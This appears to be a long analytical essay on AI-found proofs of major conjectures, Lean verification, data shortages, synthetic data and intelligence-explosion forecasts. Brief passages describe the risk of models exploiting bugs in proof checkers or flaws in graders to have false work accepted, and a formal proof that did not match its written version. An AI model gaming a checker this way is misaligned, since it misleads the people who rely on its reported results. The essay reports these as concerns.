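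The *influence* of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all strings. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, and only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of the ratio of the polynomial's variance to its degree, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can then predict the quantum computer's answer on most strings without many more looks, by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, until the polynomial is nearly constant.

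David Turturean of Physical Superintelligence found the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using the company's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run and later improved the result twice. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know how much the research system contributed compared with the model inside it.

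Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, accepted the final version. Four specialists have also understood the proof, and in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) they explain it in four main steps and connect each to earlier research. They had proved a special case in August. The new proof builds on ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, among others. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof with some more years of work.

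### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how closely the number of primes follows a smooth formula. The hypothesis states that all of them, apart from a well-understood series, lie on a single line. Earlier in 2026, an Anthropic employee challenged an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out that this brought the hypothesis no closer to a solution.

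On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof made with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's note about who did what. According to the note, Alpöge chose to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simpler problem, and guided the work to a similar situation for the real one. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

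The note gives one example of what Claude contributed. The argument derives from one by Sergei Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis for functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts how many times an expression is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude imitated this repeated counting with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the first X whole numbers, so a sum over the first million would use a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

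In the note's timeline, the proof came on 16 November, less than six weeks after an OpenAI announcement on 6 October, but the human preparation took much longer. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes Alpöge recalling that as a student he planned to work on the problem decades later and learned every tool that might be useful for it. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone.

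Alpöge's account supports Marcus on the importance of guidance in this case, but we can't tell whether guidance was indispensable without knowing what the same model does without it. OpenAI's large release of October results offers a partial comparison. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine counted 377 results in the release, most of them from a single prompt. Those problems were less famous and perhaps easier, but they did not need a mathematician to guide the work.

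### How people checked a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, because versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, includes a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves matches Mathlib's statement exactly. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

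Two of those checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Breitner had just built one of them, and explains why in *Riemann con leche* (2026). AI models had become good at finding bugs, and during 2026 they found a number of them in Lean's checkers. People began to worry that a model might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has seen no model do so unless someone asked it to. The worry is still reasonable, because training on checked answers makes the checker the teacher and rewards whatever it accepts, including a false proof that exploits a bug.

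A second proof attempt shows the value of the formal check. On the same day, a mathematician released a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert had been reading the draft for months, but Torres notes that within about eight hours of its release, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

A proof that passes the check may still be hard to understand. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had digested them, and put the result on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis last. On a first look, it seemed to him to use the full power of modern developments in several areas of number theory and geometry.

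### A five-page counterexample

The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that move every vector in a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions and complex numbers, every operator maps at least one line into itself. With infinitely many dimensions, there may be no such line. For example, the operator that shifts an endless list of numbers one place to the right and puts a zero in front maps no line into itself. But the lists that begin with zero form a smaller space, and the operator maps that space into itself.

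The question was whether every bounded operator, meaning one that stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor, maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Mathematicians had found exceptions in infinite-dimensional spaces that have a notion of length but not of angle. The question stayed open for decades for Hilbert space, which has both. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper that settles it by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

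The release credits an internal Claude research model with the result. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) independently rebuilt the Lean version, which three proof checkers accepted. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert space and not the easier setting. The proof is only five pages long, and any specialist could have written it down after thinking of it, so a computer's ability to handle long arguments cannot alone explain the result.

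### What made the proofs possible

In mathematics, these systems have exceeded the people who made them. They proved statements that specialists had tried for decades to prove, and for the invariant subspace problem, the known human contribution came after the model had found the argument. A model trained on human text can therefore exceed the human level, at least where a checker exists.

One result is hard to explain as a summary of expert opinion. The time needed to multiply two large n by n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, and researchers had been trying to find ω since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. In November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. A model that gave the most common expert opinion, as the chess models in effect did, would have answered 2.

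The models still needed human text. Their proofs rely on Stepanov's method, Reimer's ideas and large parts of modern number theory, which no model has rediscovered from the rules of logic. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go are short and its games end. Text may also explain part of the models' advantage over mathematicians. Models are trained on the literature of every branch of mathematics, while even the best specialists know only a few branches well. Blanc and colleagues told Physical Superintelligence that its proof extends several lines of research and brings them together "in a rather magical way". Combining research like this resembles the generalization that Abreu and colleagues looked for in their invented world, but at a far higher level.

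But text alone did not produce the proofs, since earlier models had read most of the same literature. Outsiders know little about how developers trained the models that found these proofs, so it is uncertain how much checked practice contributed. The clearest indication that it contributed a lot comes from DeepSeek's experiment, in which practice more than quadrupled an already pretrained model's success rate on competition problems.

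Computation at the time of use also helped, and a checker makes it far more effective. Suppose a proof needs 100 intermediate results, and the model has a 10% chance of proving each one in a single attempt. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is 1 in 10^100, too small for any amount of computing to overcome. If a checker examines each result separately, the model needs about ten attempts for each, or 1,000 in total. A proof of 17 million lines would hardly be possible without this kind of checking.

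But search needs a capable model. AlphaEvolve already combined many attempts with automatic scoring in 2025, and its improvements were small. The model that reached a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in three days was much stronger, though the research system around it may also have been better. Pretraining on human text and practice on checked answers probably account for most of that difference, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much each contributed. Search then turned a low chance of success into a finished proof.

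Both the practice and the search count against the strong form of Betker's claim. Two developers with identical text collections could produce models with very different mathematical ability, depending on how each trained its model on the model's own attempts and how much computation it allowed for the search.

### Fields without a checker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That might include much of engineering and software. Krishnamachari suggests that a program could check a model's building designs for problems, such as being unsafe or too expensive. He also mentions legal reasoning. His former student Jared Coleman works on translation into Owens Valley Paiute, a Native American language with very few written texts.

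These cases differ in how good a checker can be. Software can calculate the load on a beam quite accurately, but it can't check whether a building will please the people who use it. No similar tool can certify a legal argument, because courts disagree, and only someone who knows Paiute can judge a Paiute translation. Developers can replace the automatic check with a grading guide written by experts, or with another model acting as judge. The teacher's mistakes then enter the rewards, and a model trained for long enough will learn to exploit them. The experiments with weak teachers suggest that this may hurt performance considerably, since their results were worst when students predicted which chatbot answer people would prefer.

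Even in mathematics, a check covers only the formalized statement. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow did not match the written proof. A model's answer can therefore be graded as fully correct even if its explanation is never checked.

Skill learned with a checker might still carry over to work without one. Someone who has learned to notice errors in proofs may notice them in a business plan too. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) raises the possibility that models will instead solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs don't show which view is right, because mathematicians chose the problems and Lean checked the answers. A better test would be to train a model only on checked mathematics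 and code, then have experts grade its work in other fields.

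## Forecasts of what happens when human data runs short

Models trained by having their answers checked generate much of their own training data, but they are first pretrained on text written by people, which is in limited supply. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), written for Epoch AI, estimates how much public text there is and when a training run would use all of it.

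Villalobos and colleagues began with the web pages that search engines index. Google's index has roughly 250 billion pages, with an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. That gives about 440 trillion tokens, and allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the middle estimate to 510 trillion. They then judged that developers can train on only 10–40% of web text without noticeably harming the model, and they counted good text several times because developers can train a model on it more than once. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

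The largest known datasets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. From this trend and a projection of computing power, the researchers gave an 80% chance that models would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. A training run that used all of it, with the best balance between model size and amount of text, would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Training smaller models on more text, as developers often do, would use up the stock sooner.

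In an earlier forecast, made in 2022, the same group wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They had assumed that about half of a good training set must come from sources such as books and scientific papers. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than such sources, which made the estimated stock five times larger. It also showed that models can train on the same text more than once with little loss, which increased the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

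### Where the forecast stands in late 2026

Reported training datasets have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for its V4 models in 2026. That is about twice as many, while the trend would have brought almost a sixfold increase. The leading American companies don't publish their figures, so the largest datasets may be much bigger.

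DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens are only about a tenth of the effective stock, but that stock includes the gain from training on the same text more than once. Without repetition, the usable part of the indexed web is 10–40% of 510 trillion tokens, or between 50 and 200 trillion. DeepSeek's collection is between a sixth and two thirds that size, although some of it may come from outside the indexed web.

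Estimating from computing power gives a similar result. Forethought's rough figure for the largest current runs is 10^26 FLOP, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth in pretraining compute at fourfold a year. At that pace, runs would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about four and a half years, around 2031, which is later than the middle estimate but within the range. If the companies' unpublished runs are already larger, or use more text for their size, data will run short sooner.

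Developers are already looking for text outside the web. Landymore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models*, reports that companies buy rare old books, scan them and then destroy them. The shortage is worse in most languages than in English. According to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the same share applies to tokens, the indexed web has fewer than 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering.

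Some of the text on new web pages is written with AI, so counting new pages overstates how much human text they add. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) analysed 490,000 English pages from the Common Crawl archive. In its July 2026 sample, over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. This figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, about 10–15% of each sample, and Pew cautions that these are not a random selection.

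### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more from a limited collection of text is to train on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models to measure how much worse repeated data is than new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

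They described the value of rereading with the formula

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The constant R*, which sets how quickly repetition loses its value, came out at about 15. Four passes over a collection are then as useful as fresh text 3.7 times its size, and 16 passes are as useful as fresh text 10.5 times its size. No number of passes is more useful than fresh text 16 times its size. Mixing in computer code roughly doubled the effective amount of text, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

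Models trained too many times on a small collection memorize it and get worse on new text, but the formula assumes that another pass never does harm. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the effect of repetition directly by comparing each repeated run with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. At 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about five passes.

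Repetition hurts larger models more if the dataset stays the same size. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew with the model, the best number hardly changed. Developers who have used up the web will face the first situation, training larger models on a fixed dataset. Chai and Xiong also estimated that, with half a billion tokens, loss is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, more compute made the model worse, however they divided it between parameters and passes.

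That limit depends on the algorithm. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, while Kim and colleagues looked for recipes suited to scarce text and unlimited compute, training their models on only 200 million tokens. Their most important change was to increase *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so discourages memorizing. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay tuned this way, performance kept improving as models got larger. They then trained several models from different random starts and averaged their predictions, which helped more than training a single model with the same total number of parameters.

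| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Text the usual method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, tuned | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Many such models averaged, without limit on size or number | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations, but an average of five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched the usual method given 3.75 times as much text. The researchers also trained a single model on a mixture of the original text and text written by eight averaged models. It kept 83% of the improvement at an eighth of their combined size.

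The result partly supports Betker's claim and partly counts against it. The fitted curves for all three methods approach nearly the same floor, between 1.89 and 1.96, as one would expect if the data sets the floor. But at any finite amount of text, a better algorithm helped as much as having up to five times the data. This advantage will be the same for larger collections if the curves keep their shape. The largest collection tested had only 1.6 billion tokens, though, less than 1/100,000 of the stock of public text.

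If demand keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, even a fivefold saving would postpone the shortage by less than two years, because demand grows 5.8-fold in two years. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private messages and closed social media, which could double or triple the stock, would for the same reason delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also expect the gains from training ever larger models on a fixed dataset to level off after the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in ordinary training compute.

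### Text written by models

Models can produce text without any such limit. OpenAI's models alone reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Developers already train on machine-written text on a large scale. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists Trinity Large, a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its makers generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the dataset.

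The main worry about synthetic data is *model collapse*. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. The text got worse with each generation. By the ninth, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

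Model collapse begins with the loss of rare content. Suppose an expression occurs in one sentence out of a thousand, and each model learns from a thousand sentences written by the previous model. The chance that a sample doesn't include the expression is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Once it is missing from a sample, no later model in the chain can learn it.

Developers can avoid this by keeping the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding new data to it. A simple case shows why the difference matters. Suppose each model only estimates an average from a sample, and the first model's estimate has an expected squared error of v. The next model learns from a new sample of the same size, drawn around that estimate.

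If the new sample replaces the old one, every generation adds another v, so the error after ten generations is 10v. If all the samples stay in the collection, the sample in generation n is only 1/n of the total, so its random error shifts the estimate by 1/n as much and adds v/n². The total is then

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds 1.65v. The researchers proved a similar limit for linear regression, a standard method for fitting lines to data. In their experiments with language models and generators of images and molecules, adding data also prevented collapse.

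In this example, synthetic data does no lasting damage, but it doesn't help either, since the error never falls below v. The comparison also favoured keeping the old data because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the growing collections used more data and compute than the ones that were replaced. Their own experiment provides better evidence that synthetic text can be useful. They trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it write new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the real and synthetic text together. The second model did much better than the first. It had no new information about the world, so it must have learned more from the same 200 million tokens of real text.

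Machine-written web pages are therefore unlikely to cause collapse on their own. Developers still have copies of the web from before ChatGPT, and they can filter newer copies. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that DeepSeek filtered its web data to remove mass-produced, automatically generated text. In subjects without an automatic checker, finding synthetic data that teaches a model to do something it couldn't already do is a harder problem than avoiding collapse.

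### Three kinds of shortage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) discusses how a lack of data would affect a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster while the number of chips stays about the same. The essay separates shortages of quantity (a developer needs more data of a kind it already has), quality (it needs better examples of the same skills) and coverage (it needs data about skills missing from its collection).

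Forethought expects the quantity of data to matter least. Better software gets the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. Forethought accepts that limited text is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, but it doesn't expect an intelligence explosion to depend on having more text.

Quality is a more serious problem because of Forethought's *human-quality ceiling*, the best data that developers can readily get from human experts or from things people have built. Filtering a web collection removes text far below this ceiling. Hiring experts produces data close to it, as when OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build example financial models. Data above the ceiling can't be collected, so an AI system would have to make it, for instance by using a lot of compute to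 reason through each example. Forethought expects this to be slower but possible, because people can already set tasks that they can check but can't solve. The machine proofs of long-standing conjectures are examples of such data.

The coverage problem arises when AI systems invent new techniques. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If a model invents a replacement, nobody has written about it, and a few machine-written papers won't be enough for a model that needs many examples to learn it well. Forethought calls this disadvantage the *paradigm tax*. A model could match human researchers on the techniques in its training data and fall behind them again on the ones it invents. Developers could address this by having models write a large and varied body of text about each new technique, or by finding algorithms that learn from fewer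 examples.

Forethought would be surprised if these effects more than doubled the length of an explosion. One can roughly check this using Patel and Han's finding that better data produced about two thirds of recent progress on a logarithmic scale, and better recipes one third. If data quality improves half as fast above the ceiling, the overall pace falls to 1/3 + 1/3, or two thirds of its former level, and each step takes 50% longer. To double the length, data improvement would have to slow to a quarter of its former pace. If it stopped altogether, each step would take three times as long. Forethought's limit is therefore plausible but not very certain, especially since the two-thirds share comes from small models.

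### Whether progress would still accelerate

Forethought mainly argues that such handicaps slow progress without stopping its acceleration. In a footnote, it supposes that an explosion would take 4 months to reach somewhat superhuman AI and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With a handicap, these might become 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step would still be much shorter than the first.

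This is correct if the handicap is the same at every step. If each step takes 50% longer, steps of 12, 6 and 3 months become 18, 9 and 4.5 months. But the handicap could grow. The table shows the length of each step in months under different assumptions.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 times as long at every step | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
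| 1.5 times at first, growing by half each step | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| 1.5 times at first, doubling each step | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 1.5 times at first, tripling each step | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 |
| Six extra months at every step | 18 | 12 | 9 | 7.5 |

Without the handicap, each step here takes half as long as the one before. Progress therefore still accelerates as long as the handicap less than doubles from one step to the next. If the handicap exactly doubles, progress continues at a steady pace, and if it grows faster than that, progress slows down. Even when progress still accelerates, the handicap can cause a long delay. With no handicap, all the steps together take 24 months, however many there are. With a constant handicap they take 36 months, and with one that grows by half at each step they take 72.

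The last row describes a delay that AI cannot shorten, such as waiting for the results of an experiment. The steps still get shorter, but none can take less than six months.

Forethought argues that the handicap stays constant because human examples are equally lacking at every step above the human-quality ceiling. It also considers a model in which progress speeds up after passing the ceiling. This could happen if data has been getting harder to improve as it approached the ceiling, because past trends would already include a slowdown that ends once the ceiling is passed. The paradigm tax might also disappear once AI systems learn as efficiently as people.

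There are also reasons to expect the handicap to grow. The first new technique might be a variation on the transformer, which has been written about extensively, while the fifth might have nothing in common with it. Each generation would also depend more on text written by earlier ones, whose errors could build up if no checker removes them. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. One reader of the essay objected that an explosion may be unable to start until AI learns as efficiently as people, because good judgement about a changing field requires learning from few examples.

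A lack of compute could also prevent the acceleration, as Forethought concedes, because some new algorithms show their value only in large training runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate whether more research labour can make up for limited compute. It can in one version of the paper's model, but not in another that focuses on the largest-scale experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize.

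### Skills that need practice in the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce a system that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people target it. Reed expects an AI system that improves itself inside a data centre to keep improving on tests while falling short in the world outside.

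Reed observes that models become good at what they practise. For most jobs, the web has descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work step by step. Programming is the main exception, because the code is itself the work. In Reed's words, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of investment in a young company). Training on text about such tasks is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed argues that a more sample-efficient algorithm would not help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

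Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because a system that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is any good. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a common test. In business, some information doesn't exist until customers make their choices, so no simulator could contain it.

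Forethought argues that a learning algorithm carries over to new fields much better than a trained model does. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images and sound. Evolution shaped human learning long before anyone did advanced mathematics. An algorithm developed on many different digital tasks might therefore work in the physical economy too, and a company would then need only modest amounts of real data. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience for each job.

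Reed's argument is weakest where it treats missing data as an insurmountable obstacle. A new employee also starts with no record of the job, and learns it by doing it for a few weeks or months. A system that learned equally fast could do the same. But Reed is right that the practice has to happen in the real world, and that some of it can't be sped up. Reed also has some support from Go, where programs that had only played themselves lost to a simple trick that those games had never exposed.

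People who build training tasks report a shortage of experts. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes practice environments for several leading AI developers. Building tasks that teach a model to resist malicious instructions requires experts at attacking models, and there are few to hire. McIntyre warns that trying to go too quickly will "just produce slop".

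In the same article, Reed extends the argument to AI research, which depends on unwritten skills such as running large computing clusters and judging which experiments are worthwhile. Reed thinks that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and many such delays would add several years to the process. Forethought considers a shortage of this kind plausible before AI research is automated, but much less important afterwards. The article concludes that the two sides disagree mostly about timing.

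### Two forecasts from November 2026

In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel called data the black hole at the centre of AI. On 13 November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

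The speed of progress in mathematics, where models can practise and have their answers checked, was a major reason. A computer can also measure many results in AI research, such as the loss a new design reaches, although each measurement takes far more compute than checking a proof. The first half of the forecast follows fairly naturally from this. The second half also requires success in fields without a checker. Reed could accept every proof and still reject the second half, because mathematics, like programming, consists of text.

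Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected the Chinchilla constants, forecasts later dates. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Patel's and Erdil's forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest. Patel's 2030 date is about what AI will be able to do, while Erdil's 2040 date is about when it will have taken over all work. A ten-year gap is roughly what one would expect if Reed is right that each field needs its own practice. But Forethought guesses that after an explosion, AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year. Combined with Patel's date, that guess would put most of this automation in the early 2030s.

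### A model that has read nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether a model can go beyond its data in science. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis means this as a test for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities, which he expects within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026).

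Much of what Einstein used was already in print by 1911. He had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Hermann Minkowski had described space and time as a single geometry, mathematicians had worked out how to calculate in curved spaces, and astronomers had found a small drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, that Newton's theory did not explain. The model would have to connect these results, as in the third kind of transcendence that Abreu and colleagues describe, and then find the right equations. The answer is also easy to grade, because the correct theory accounts for Mercury's drift.

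Some language models already learn only from old text. Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues (2025) created Ranke-4B, a series of models with 4 billion parameters, each trained on 80 billion tokens from before a cut-off date. The earliest cut-off, 1913, is close to the date Hassabis chose, but Einstein and Marcel Grossmann had published an outline of general relativity by then, so this model would have an easier task.

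The shortage of text makes the test hard to interpret. Ranke-4B trained on 400 times fewer tokens than DeepSeek's latest models, and a model of its size would probably fail at modern physics problems too. Its failure would therefore be weak evidence about whether a larger model could make discoveries. Scanning more old books would add some text, and the methods of Kim and colleagues might let a model learn as much as it would from several times more text, but neither would bring the total close to what current models use.

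A success could also mislead. A modern preface in a scanned book might reveal the answer, and so might the wording of the question, since asking for a theory of gravity based on curved space gives the main idea. The practice problems are a subtler risk, because the people who choose them know the later physics. A later cut-off would reduce the shortage of text. For example, researchers could train a model on everything up to 2020, including most of the web, and test whether it can derive results that scientists found afterwards.
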